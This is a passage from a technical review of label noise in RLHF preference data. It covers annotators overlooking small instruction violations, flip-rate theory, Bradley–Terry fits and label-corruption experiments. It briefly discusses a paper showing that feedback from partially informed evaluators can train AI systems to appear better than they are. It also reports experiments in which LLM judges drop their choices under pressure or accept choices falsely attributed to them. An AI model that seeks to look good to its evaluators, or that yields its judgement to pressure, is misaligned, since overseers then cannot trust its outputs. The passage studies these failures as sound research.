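| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste, not annotation errors. That is reasonable for requests that leave length and format open, but less so for requests that constrain them. Their list of causes doesn't include broken instructions. If a prompt demands three bullets, a disagreement about format may mean that one annotator didn't count them. The sample also contains only pairs on which people disagreed, so a violation that every annotator overlooked would not appear.

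The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored two responses about as far apart when annotators were divided as when agreement was high, although they should give nearly equal scores to responses that divide annotators. When most annotators called a MultiPref pair a tie, a model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 66%, compared with 79% when the annotators agreed on a winner. A large reward margin is therefore poor evidence that the annotators saw a clear difference.

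Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators sometimes have no view and answer because the task requires it, or make up a preference on the spot from whatever catches their eye. They propose testing for consistency, for example by checking whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. In two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, they found that inconsistent annotators' ratings were skewed in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of annotator would not cancel this skew.

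These results concern contested value judgements, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be more stable where one response is clearly better. Whether a summary contains the word "however" is not contested. But a consistency test would not detect an annotator who overlooks the word every time. It would also miss their example of a consistent but misdirected rating, in which an annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative".

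### Labels written by language models

Developers also use language models as annotators. Yan and colleagues tested a labelling system based on GPT-4 on 85 pairs, chosen mainly from cases where Baichuan's experts and the outsiders had disagreed. The system agreed with the experts on 64% of these pairs and with the outsiders on only 44%. Yan and colleagues present the 64% as a drop from the outsiders' 70% agreement with the experts, but the comparison is misleading because of how the 85 pairs were chosen.

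Wu tried a similar swap on 15 language models. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly attributed the opposite choice to it in the next message. Nine of the models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. When the first answer was a label without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models became significantly more likely to accept, while six still objected almost every time.

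Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but argued for the other response, the median model switched to that response 91.4% of the time. The median covers 13 models because a coding error invalidated the condition for two others. As with the human participants, the results show how easily a judge abandons a choice, not how often the choice is wrong. A labelling pipeline normally records the first answer without challenging it.

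IF-RewardBench gives a better idea of how often machine-written labels reflect violations. Without a checklist, Gemini-3-Flash chose the more compliant response in about 76% of pairs, but Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did so in only about 53%, slightly better than chance. The benchmark's prompt put instruction following first, so ordinary labelling might do worse if its prompt doesn't.

Bugs in the software around the model can also make machine-written labels wrong. Wu reports that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-written ratings, and that correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Wu cites no original account of the bug, so the figure needs independent confirmation. A small correction can also reverse the order of two responses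 with similar scores, so the figure isn't equivalent to a 50% error rate in judgement.

### How often does a preference reflect a small violation?

For human labels, the noticing rate $q$ matters most here, and agreement figures don't measure it. The closest evidence comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), in which one group of crowdworkers gave 900 responses an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same responses for ten types of error, including failure to follow the prompt's formatting or length requirements.

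People rarely miss gross failures. When Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses that belonged to a different prompt, annotators rated them below the other response over 97% of the time. They also fitted a regression to the error marks to see how smaller faults affected the overall score. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less.

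These regression weights don't measure how often annotators notice errors. If a type of error lowers the score by 0.2 points on average, every annotator may have noticed it and deducted 0.2 points, or one in five may have noticed it and deducted a whole point.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues checked some responses themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers' marks. They found factual errors in 20.3% of ordinary responses, while the crowdworkers marked factual errors in only 4.3%. If the checked sample was typical, the crowdworkers caught at most about a fifth of these errors, even though they had been told to look facts up. When a hidden instruction made the responses more assertive, the researchers found errors in 24.6% and the crowdworkers in 2.2%, so the crowdworkers caught at most 9% of them. A confident style seems to make factual errors harder to notice,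 and B's richer writing could make a forbidden word harder to notice too.

There was no such gap for formatting errors. The crowdworkers marked them in 3.2% of ordinary responses, where the researchers found none, and in the other groups the crowdworkers' rate was higher than the researchers' or about the same. This is weak evidence that people seldom miss such violations, because false alarms can offset missed errors in a total, and the percentages imply that the researchers found only about half a dozen formatting errors altogether. Many prompts also asked for a summary or for advice on how to do something, with no word limit or forbidden word, so there were few constraints to violate.

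The people who marked errors also had a list of things to check, which annotators giving an overall preference often lack. The list seems to matter. When people gave an overall score after checking for errors, their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the scores of people who had not seen the list. The rate at which annotators notice violations therefore depends on their instructions as well as on the violation, and it is probably lower when they give an ordinary preference than when they check specifically for violations. Even such checks are far from perfect, as the human baseline on IF-RewardBench showed.

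Combining the overall ratings in InstructGPT's evaluation data with the labellers' separate constraint labels would show how often a response that failed the constraint was still rated above one that met it. But OpenAI published the constraint labels only as averages for each model. Even the full data would leave out violations that the labeller overlooked both when rating the response and when labelling the constraint, so a program or another reader would have to find those.

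Researchers could also estimate the rate from public voting data. On compar:IA, a French government website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. Researchers could select prompts with a word limit or another checkable constraint and count how often people voted for a response that broke it. Because the answers come from different models, it would be hard to tell whether people had missed the violation or had seen it and still preferred the answer because it was better in other ways.

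A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Annotators would compare two good summaries, and half of them would see a version in which one summary had a "however" added. They would then say whether they had seen the word. The difference in votes between the two halves would show how often the word decided the choice. None of these studies ran such a test, so they give no good estimate of how often annotators notice a forbidden word or a similarly small violation, and any value of $q$ in a calculation is an assumption.

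## What does label noise do to the pairwise objective in theory?

Nobody has a good estimate of how often annotators notice a small violation, so theory is most useful for working out how often they would have to notice it for a reward model to learn the constraint. The answer depends on whether the label errors are random or systematic. Random errors mostly slow learning, but systematic errors can put the loss's minimum at the wrong ranking, in which case more data makes the reward model learn that ranking more reliably.

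### Random flips

Suppose that a share $p$ of labels would favour A over B if nobody made mistakes, and that each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the pair contains. A label for A is either a preference for A that survives or a preference for B that flips, so the observed share is

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. If $e$ is below one half, the observed share is closer to one half than the true share but on the same side of it, so the response that should win still wins more often.

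The reward margin also shrinks. The table shows this for a pair with a true margin of 2, which annotators would label correctly 88% of the time if no labels were flipped.

| Flip rate | Observed share for the better response | Margin that fits the labels | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 2.00 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.42 | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 73% | 0.99 | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.63 | 6.3× |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.31 | 25× |

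The last column is $1/(1-2e)^2$. Flips reduce the signal by a factor of $1-2e$ and leave the sampling noise about the same, and since sampling noise falls with the square root of the number of pairs, the number of pairs has to grow with the square of the loss in signal. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a bound with this form. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and they show that the estimation error is at most of order

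$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ the number of parameters. To keep the error constant, $n$ has to grow as $d/(1-2e)^2$. The proof assumes that the model is linear in fixed features, that the training responses cover those features well, and that the flip rate is known. The method also applies to reward models.

Their result is for a corrected loss, because the ordinary one is biased. If $\ell$ is the loss for the label as recorded and $\ell'$ the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

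$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell - e\,\ell'}{1-2e}$$

For the untrained reward model from earlier, a label for A has a loss of 0.974 and a label for B has a loss of 0.474. With a flip rate of 0.2, the corrected losses are 1.141 and 0.307. If A is the right answer, 80% of labels are for A and 20% are for B, so the average corrected loss is 0.974, the same as with a clean label. The flip rate is unknown in practice, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation.

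### When do errors leave the ranking intact?

Label errors can depend on content without changing the ranking. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) lets every item have its own flip rate. For preference data, an item is a pair of responses and its label is the winner. The paper proves that the best possible classifier is the same for clean and noisy labels as long as every flip rate is below one half. A classifier's excess error on clean labels is then at most $1/(1-2\rho)$ times its excess error on noisy ones, where $\rho$ is the highest flip rate. This factor is 10 when $\rho = 0.45$.

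The theorem guarantees that label noise preserves the winner of each pair, but not the size of the margin. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer the better response in one pair and 70% in another. If the flip rates are 0.4 and 0.05, the observed shares are 58% and 68%, so the clearer preference now looks weaker. A reward model trained on these labels would learn a smaller margin for the first pair than for the second, when it should be larger.

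The result also requires a model flexible enough to fit each kind of pair separately. Menon and colleagues cite a result by Long and Servedio that, for linear models trained with the usual convex losses, even uniform random label flips can reduce accuracy to roughly that of guessing. A large network is far more flexible than a linear model, but it needs data on each kind of pair to fit them separately.

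Errors may also be more common in one direction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the observed share as $(1-\varepsilon_0)\,p + \varepsilon_1(1-p)$, where $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ are the probabilities that a preference for the first or second response, respectively, is flipped. When annotators overlook a violation, the errors mostly favour the violating response. If the first response is the compliant one and every error favours the other, $\varepsilon_1$ is zero, and a compliant response that 90% of careful annotators would choose loses its majority once $\varepsilon_0$ exceeds 0.44. With equal rates it would keep its majority up to 0.5. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for neural networks, which in the limit of unlimited data tolerate symmetric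 flip rates up to one half but do worse as the difference between the two rates grows.

For reward models in particular, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the right goal is order consistency. A learned reward is order-consistent if it ranks responses as the true reward does, whatever the size of the margins. This is enough for picking the best of several responses, and it means that shrunken margins alone do no harm there. (In reinforcement learning the size of the margins does matter, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weighed against them.)

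Their theorem says roughly that a reward model that agrees with the annotations will also agree with the true ranking. It rests on an assumption about annotators. If two responses differ in true reward by $\Delta r$, annotators pick the better one with probability $\xi(\Delta r)$, which is never below one half and rises with the difference. Suppose the reward model's ranking matches at least a share $1-\delta\varepsilon$ of the annotations, with $\varepsilon$ below 0.15. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the reward differences, its agreement with the true ranking is at least

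$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\xi^2 + \varepsilon\,(1-\xi)^2$$

This guarantee is weak at realistic noise levels. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the guaranteed agreement with the true ranking is 58% when annotators are right 80% of the time and 45%, which is worse than guessing, when they are right 70% of the time. The theorem also requires the reward model to match more than 85% of annotations, while OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT matched about 72%. The theorem is therefore better support for the idea of order consistency than a guarantee that any existing reward model has it.

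The assumption about annotators matters more than the numbers. Omitting required bullet points and using a forbidden "however" may be equally bad for the user, but annotators notice missing bullet points far more easily. Their accuracy therefore doesn't depend on $\Delta r$ alone, and nothing ensures that it stays above one half. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each annotator misjudges the two responses by random amounts whose difference is centred on zero. Annotators who miss the "however" all overrate B, so their errors are not centred on zero.

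### When annotators overlook the violation

None of these papers calculates how often annotators must notice a violation for the ranking to be correct. The derivation below is original, and its values for $q$ and $s$ are assumed, not measured.

An annotator notices the violation with probability $q$ and then picks the compliant response. Otherwise the annotator judges by everything else and picks the compliant response with probability $s$. If the two responses are equally well written, $s$ is 0.5. If the violating response is better written, as B is, $s$ is lower. The compliant response wins with probability

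$$W = q + (1-q)\,s$$

This exceeds one half only if

$$q > \frac{0.5 - s}{1 - s}$$

| $s$ | Noticing rate needed | Compliant response wins at $q=0.2$ | Compliant response wins at $q=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any above 0 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 52% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.286 | 44% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 36% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.444 | 28% | 46% |

Suppose only 30% of annotators who miss the "however" prefer A. If one annotator in five notices the word and picks A, A wins 44% of the labels. Collecting ten times as many labels only makes the estimate of 44% more precise. In Menon and colleagues' terms, the flip rate for this pair is $(1-q)(1-s) = 0.56$, just too high for their guarantee to hold.

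Labels can still favor the compliant response when few annotators notice the word. If two responses are equally well written, the annotators who miss the word split evenly between them, so those who notice it create a majority for the compliant one. At a noticing rate of 0.2, the compliant response wins 60% of the time. When the responses differ in style, the outcome depends on the noticing rate relative to the advantage in style. If good writing also hides violations, as the results of Hosking and colleagues on assertive responses suggest, $q$ is lowest where $s$ is low.

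*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of preference training, a network learns the wrong ranking as readily as the right one. If every flip probability $\epsilon$ becomes $1-\epsilon$, the reward margins on new examples follow exactly the opposite course during training. The training curve therefore would not show whether most of the labels were correct or mistaken.

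The corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues makes the error worse in this case. If developers assume a uniform flip rate of 0.2, the correction converts an observed share of 44% to an estimated true share of $(0.44 - 0.2)/0.6 = 40\%$. This widens the preference for B because the correction is designed to undo shrinkage towards one half, which did not cause the observed preference here.

Filtering has a similar weakness, because methods for cleaning preference data often look for labels that conflict with what a model has learned from the rest, and here those labels come from the minority who noticed the violation. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that noise correlated with features is much harder to identify and filter than uniform noise. Most methods for noisy labels still assume error rates that are uniform within a class,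 according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), whereas errors in preference data typically depend on the individual prompt and responses.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) is the closest published theory of overlooked violations. It models evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did, and proves that reinforcement learning from their feedback can produce systems that appear to do better than they do. Those evaluators lack access to the missing information, whereas annotators who overlook a "however" have it on the screen. The effect on the label is the same, but asking annotators to check for the word would help only in the second case.

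### How many pairs would it take?

Even when the labels favour the compliant response, the next obstacle is that few pairs contain the relevant difference. The numbers below are again an original calculation.

Suppose the compliant response wins 60% of the relevant pairs, as with equal style and a noticing rate of 0.2. To tell 60% from 50% with a conventional two-sided test (5% significance and 80% power), a statistician needs

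$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

or about 200 pairs. If 20% of the labels also flip at random, the 60% becomes 56%, and the requirement rises to about 540 pairs. This is again the factor of 2.8. For equally well-written responses, the number is roughly $7.84/q^2$ without random flips, so a noticing rate of 5% would require about 3,100.

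A pair is relevant if exactly one of its responses breaks the constraint. If 1% of a dataset's pairs are relevant, the dataset needs about 20,000 pairs in total, or 54,000 with random label flips. HH-RLHF, with 160,000 pairs, would be large enough. But if only one pair in 10,000 is relevant, the dataset needs 2 million pairs, or 5.4 million with flips, and few datasets are that large. For a rule against one particular word, the rate is probably closer to one in 10,000, since users forbid many different words and most responses avoid them.

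An observed share of 44% is as far from one half as 56% is, so about 540 relevant pairs would also be enough to conclude, wrongly, that B beats A.

These figures are a guide, not a strict minimum. The statistician knows which pairs are relevant and tests only one hypothesis, while a reward model has to learn that the forbidden word matters, among the many other differences between two responses. But a reward model doesn't have to pass a significance test. With only 50 relevant pairs and a true share of 60%, a majority of the labels favor the response without the forbidden word about 90% of the time.

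### Transfer and pretrained knowledge

The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats each constraint as something the reward model learns from scratch. Sun and colleagues point out that reward models could not work without sharing information between responses. In a public chatbot ranking they describe, 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model had over 26,000 on average. In reward-model training, each response typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model can still score new responses because it predicts the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and similar texts have similar embeddings.

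Sharing one feature across constraints could greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a dataset covers 20 kinds of constraint, each relevant to 1% of pairs, with no overlap. If the network represented all of them through one feature, "breaks an instruction in the prompt", every relevant pair would help set the same penalty. One pair in five would then be relevant, so getting 200 relevant pairs would require a dataset of 1,000 pairs instead of 20,000. The penalty learned from violations that annotators easily notice, such as missing bullets, could even apply to ones they usually miss.

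This only works if the pretrained model already represents the fact that "however" breaks the rule in this prompt. Some evidence suggests that pretrained representations contain much of what a reward model needs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) trained only a linear layer on the frozen embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs. The resulting model's rankings matched 74% to 82% of the test labels, depending on the dataset. But those labels came from Skywork-V2-8B, which orders only about 57% of pairs correctly on IF-RewardBench, so matching them is little evidence that a model can detect fine-grained violations.

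The same idea enters the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues through $d$, the number of parameters that training has to estimate. There is less to estimate if one direction in the representation stands for compliance. But transfer can also work against the constraint. If rich writing is a common reason for preferences throughout the dataset, the network learns the value of rich writing quickly and precisely, and applies it even to the rare pairs in which a violation should have mattered more.

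### What does the objective recover when the labels don't follow Bradley–Terry?

Labels from inattentive annotators don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single reward, because no single penalty for a violation matches its effect in every pair. At a noticing rate of 0.2, a violation lowers a response's log odds of winning by 0.41 if the two responses are equally well written, 0.61 if the violating one is better written ($s = 0.3$), and 0.31 if it is worse ($s = 0.7$).

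Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases training converges to the closest Bradley–Terry approximation of the true preference probabilities. Up to a constant, the expected loss is the average over pairs of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true preference probability and the model's prediction. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only if they are equal. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears, so a poor fit on rare pairs adds little to the loss.

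Suppose annotators compare A, B and the edited copy of B without the "however", and all three pairs are equally common. With a noticing rate of 0.2 and the same style advantage as before, the labels and the best Bradley–Terry fit are as follows.

| Pair | Share of labels for the first | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copy against B | 60% | 62% |
| Edited copy against A | 70% | 68% |
| B against A | 56% | 58% |

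The fitted rewards are about 0.77 for the edited copy, 0.30 for B and 0 for A. The reward model has learned a penalty of about 0.47 for the forbidden word, so it correctly ranks the edited copy above B. It still ranks B above A because the better writing adds about 0.77, more than the penalty takes away. A reward model can therefore penalize a violation and still give a higher reward to the response that contains it.

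The same ranking follows from a result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), which studies preferences that depend on information missing from the reward model's input, in this case whether the annotator noticed the word. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability of beating the alternatives. The edited copy wins 65% of its comparisons on average, B wins 48% and A wins 37%. If only a minority of annotators notice violations, their votes lower B's average but don't necessarily put it below A's.

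The learned reward also doesn't show how the annotators were divided. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. A margin of 0.41 could mean that every annotator slightly prefers compliance, or that one in five noticed a serious violation and the rest guessed. Fang and colleagues propose a model that learns a mean and a variance for each response. They prove that preference pairs alone can't determine both, but that adding two coarse quality labels per response is enough.

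Even uniform random flips break the Bradley–Terry pattern, because they shrink large margins more than small ones. With a flip rate of 0.2, no observed margin can exceed 1.39. Suppose response A is truly 4.0 points better than a baseline, and annotators compare the two directly. Response B is only 3.8 points better than the baseline, but annotators compare it only with response C, which is 1.9 points above the baseline, and then compare C with the baseline. A's margin over the baseline shrinks to 1.32. The other two margins shrink to about 0.95 each and add up to 1.91, so B ends up with a higher reward than A. Uniform flips can therefore reverse the order of responses that annotators never compare directly, even though they preserve the winner in every pair that annotators do compare. The corrected loss prevents this if the flip rate is uniform and known.

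Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on synthetic preferences that followed Bradley–Terry and on an altered set that did not but had the same closest Bradley–Terry approximation. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were about equally close to the target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 for the original preferences and 0.066 for the altered ones, and more data could not fully remove this difference.

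They also warn that the model may not suit pairs in which one response is an edited version of the other. Their guarantee holds if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, which is false for B and its edited copy. But their condition for a Bradley–Terry fit is weaker than independence. If each response appears in only one pair and annotators sometimes disagree, some pair of scores exactly reproduces the share of annotators who preferred each response. The warning matters more if the same responses also appear in other comparisons, or if the edited copy wins every time, because then no finite difference in scores is large enough.

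### Margin and connectivity

Given enough data, training reaches the best Bradley–Terry approximation. The amount needed depends on two properties that Pukdee and colleagues call margin and connectivity. The margin is the true difference in reward between two responses. A model ranks them correctly as long as its error in estimating that difference is smaller than the difference itself, so small margins require precise estimates.

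Connectivity measures whether the training pairs can distinguish between reward functions that would behave differently on the test responses. Suppose two reward functions are identical except that one penalises forbidden words. They assign the same margin to any pair in which both responses, or neither, contain a forbidden word. If every training pair is like this, both functions fit the data equally well, and connectivity is zero.

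Formally, connectivity is the smallest value, over all pairs of reward functions $f$ and $g$ that the model can represent, of

$$\frac{\text{average squared difference between the margins of } f \text{ and } g \text{ on training pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over test responses to the same prompt}}$$

In the example, if 1% of training pairs differ in the violation and half of the test responses contain it, the ratio is 0.01/0.25, so connectivity is at most 0.04. This bound is low because the relevant pairs are rare. With 100 times as many of them, connectivity could be 100 times higher.

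Accuracy then has a lower bound. For any threshold $k$, it is at least

$$P(\text{margin} \ge k) - \frac{D \times \text{complexity}}{k^2 \times \text{connectivity}}$$

where $D$ is a constant and the complexity term falls as the number of pairs grows and rises with the flexibility of the model. The $k^2$ means that halving the margin has the same effect on the second term as dividing connectivity by four. A fine-grained violation suffers on both counts, since inattentive annotators produce a small margin and rare violations produce low connectivity. The bound assumes that the labels follow Bradley–Terry, so it doesn't cover the additional error from a poor fit.

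In simulations with 16 items, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but improving connectivity made no difference when the margins were too small. In the experiment on real data with the linear layer, SHP had the highest connectivity of the four datasets to the UltraFeedback test set and reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback itself reached 82.2%, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins. This evidence is weaker than the simulations because four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margins, and UltraFeedback's training pairs have the advantage of coming from the same source as the test set.

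### A scaling law for comparisons

The results so far concern how accurately a reward model can learn. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, instead study how much true reward a language model can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their theory, the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ limits how far the tuned language model may move from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their upper bound is

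$$\text{gain} \le v\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2aM)\}}$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses and $a$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds however the reward model is trained. They also construct a set of comparisons that achieves a gain of the same order.

The logarithm comes from choosing the best of many random draws. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the best of $M$ responses is about $v\sqrt{2\log M}$ above the average, so each further improvement requires many more candidates. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ from its value at 600 comparisons takes $600^4$ comparisons, or about 130 billion. The other limit, $K$, often applies first. Picking the best of eight responses corresponds to a $K$ of only about 1.2, and once $\log(1+2aM)$ exceeds that, more comparisons no longer raise the upper bound.

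Under Bradley–Terry noise, the upper bound stays the same, and the guaranteed gain keeps the same form with a constant that depends on the noise. To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In the noisy condition, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward without noise and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, while with noise $\log M$ fitted slightly better. Logarithmic growth clearly fits the data better than growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, but the results for the smallest model don't show which logarithmic form is right.

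The law describes the average reward, to which a rare violation, such as using a forbidden word, contributes little. It also assumes that each label is more likely than not to favour the truly better response. If annotators overlook the forbidden word in response B and choose B 56% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model of their labels gives B the higher "true" reward. The measured gain can then follow the law's curve closely while the language model uses the forbidden word more often.

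## What happens when labels are corrupted on purpose?

Researchers can test the theory by taking an existing preference dataset, swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of pairs, and retraining the reward model. Accuracy usually falls slowly until a large share of the labels are wrong. This is only weak evidence that a reward model can learn a constraint such as the ban on "however" from noisy labels, because accuracy on a whole test set barely reflects rare, small differences, and random swaps don't resemble the errors of annotators who overlook a word.

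### Accuracy under random flips

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS (votes from a chatbot comparison site) and SafeRLHF (comparisons about safety). They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and concluded that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong, but their figures are less favourable. The table shows each model's accuracy when trained with 30% of labels flipped, as a share of its accuracy when trained with none flipped.

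| Training data | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

These percentages look better than they are, because guessing already gets half of the pairs right. If a reward model scores 65% with clean labels, a coin flip keeps 50/65, or 77%, of that accuracy. The worst result in the table, 78.9%, would then be barely better than guessing. At the same clean accuracy, the best result, 95.4%, would be a fall from 65% to 62%, which is a fifth of the lead over guessing. (The 65% is an assumption, but reward models on HH-RLHF often score about that.)

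Llama2-7B-chat did much better on HH-RLHF than Llama2-7B. Its developers had tuned it with human feedback that included part of HH-RLHF, so it may have already learned some of the preferences that the flipped labels obscured.

Redundancy in the data probably explains much of the robustness. According to the formula for random flips, flipping 30% of the labels has about the same effect as discarding 84% of the pairs, since $(1-2\times 0.3)^2 = 0.16$. Shen and colleagues found that 10–25% of HH-RLHF is enough to reach 95% of the full dataset's accuracy, so a model can lose most of the data and still do well on average. But redundancy and robustness match only roughly across datasets. SafeRLHF needs at least half of its pairs to reach the same level, yet three of the four models lost less accuracy to flips on it than on HH-RLHF.

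The predicted probabilities changed more visibly than the accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the probability the models assigned to the better response moved towards 50%. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, calibration error (the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed shares) fell from 0.183 with no flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped, apparently because the flips made the model less overconfident. The lower error isn't evidence of better ranking, because a model that assigns 50% to every pair has a calibration error of zero.

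At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information about which response is better. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model dropped to chance on RewardBench at this rate. A second model in the same test, which judges responses against written rubrics, still ranked some pairs correctly. It can't have learned that from the labels, so the ability must come from the language model it started from.

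### Margins shrink faster than accuracy

Wu ran a more detailed version of the experiment on HH-RLHF, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs, and left the test labels unchanged. Wu trained two reward models, one using DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) with five random seeds at each flip rate, and the other using Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) with three seeds at each. The table gives the results for DeBERTa.

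| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Share of the lead over chance lost | Pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% | – |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | all | 44% |

When 10% of the labels were flipped, the model reversed its ranking on about 11% of the test pairs. About 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 0.9 percentage points. The flips may not have caused all of these reversals, since two models trained from different seeds also disagree on close pairs.

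The average reward margin fell faster than accuracy. Wu estimates from a fitted curve that the margin halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. If training reproduced the observed label shares exactly, small margins would halve at a flip rate of 25% and large ones at lower rates. DeBERTa fits that prediction but Gemma doesn't, so Gemma's margins depend on more than the label shares. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but the two models also differ in architecture and learning rate.

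The reversed rankings are better evidence of damage than the halved margin. Smaller margins do no harm if every ranking stays the same, and in reinforcement learning a developer could compensate for halved margins by halving $\beta$.

Flipping 30% of the labels also made the model less sure of its rankings without teaching it the opposite ones. Wu found that the share of test pairs the model ranked both confidently and correctly fell from 39% with the original labels to almost none with 50% flipped, while confident wrong predictions did not increase. Shen and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their predicted probabilities.

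Errors in the test labels may hide part of the loss in accuracy. If a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random, the gap between measured accuracy and 50% is the true gap multiplied by $1-2e$. The 63% agreement on HH-RLHF implied an error rate of about 25% if errors are independent. At that rate, a measured loss of 4.5 points would mean a true loss of about 9 points. The "clean" training labels contain the same kinds of error, so the experiment measures the effect of adding noise to data that was already noisy.

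Statistical tests can detect the corruption. In Wu's experiment, a test comparing which pairs two models rank correctly detected it in 64% of comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped, and in all of them when 20% were flipped. But the test needs a model trained on clean labels, which developers normally don't have.

### Length and best-of-N selection

Noise also made the rewards depend more on length. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. With 50% flipped it was 0.15, but the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, reached 0.39. Wu describes a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, which compares a Pearson correlation with a rank correlation. Even a Pearson correlation of 0.29 means length accounts for only about 8% of the variation in reward.

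Nearly every pair of responses differs in length, so a reward model has far more data for learning a preference for length than for learning to penalise one forbidden word. This may be why the length preference persisted despite the noise. But it can't explain the result at 50% noise, where the labels favour longer or shorter responses only by chance. The preference there probably comes from the pretrained network.

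Wu then tested the corrupted reward models on best-of-N selection. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from sets of up to 64, and the clean reward model scored the selected responses. Selecting with the clean model raised this score by 0.335, while selecting with the model trained on 50% flipped labels was no better than selecting at random.

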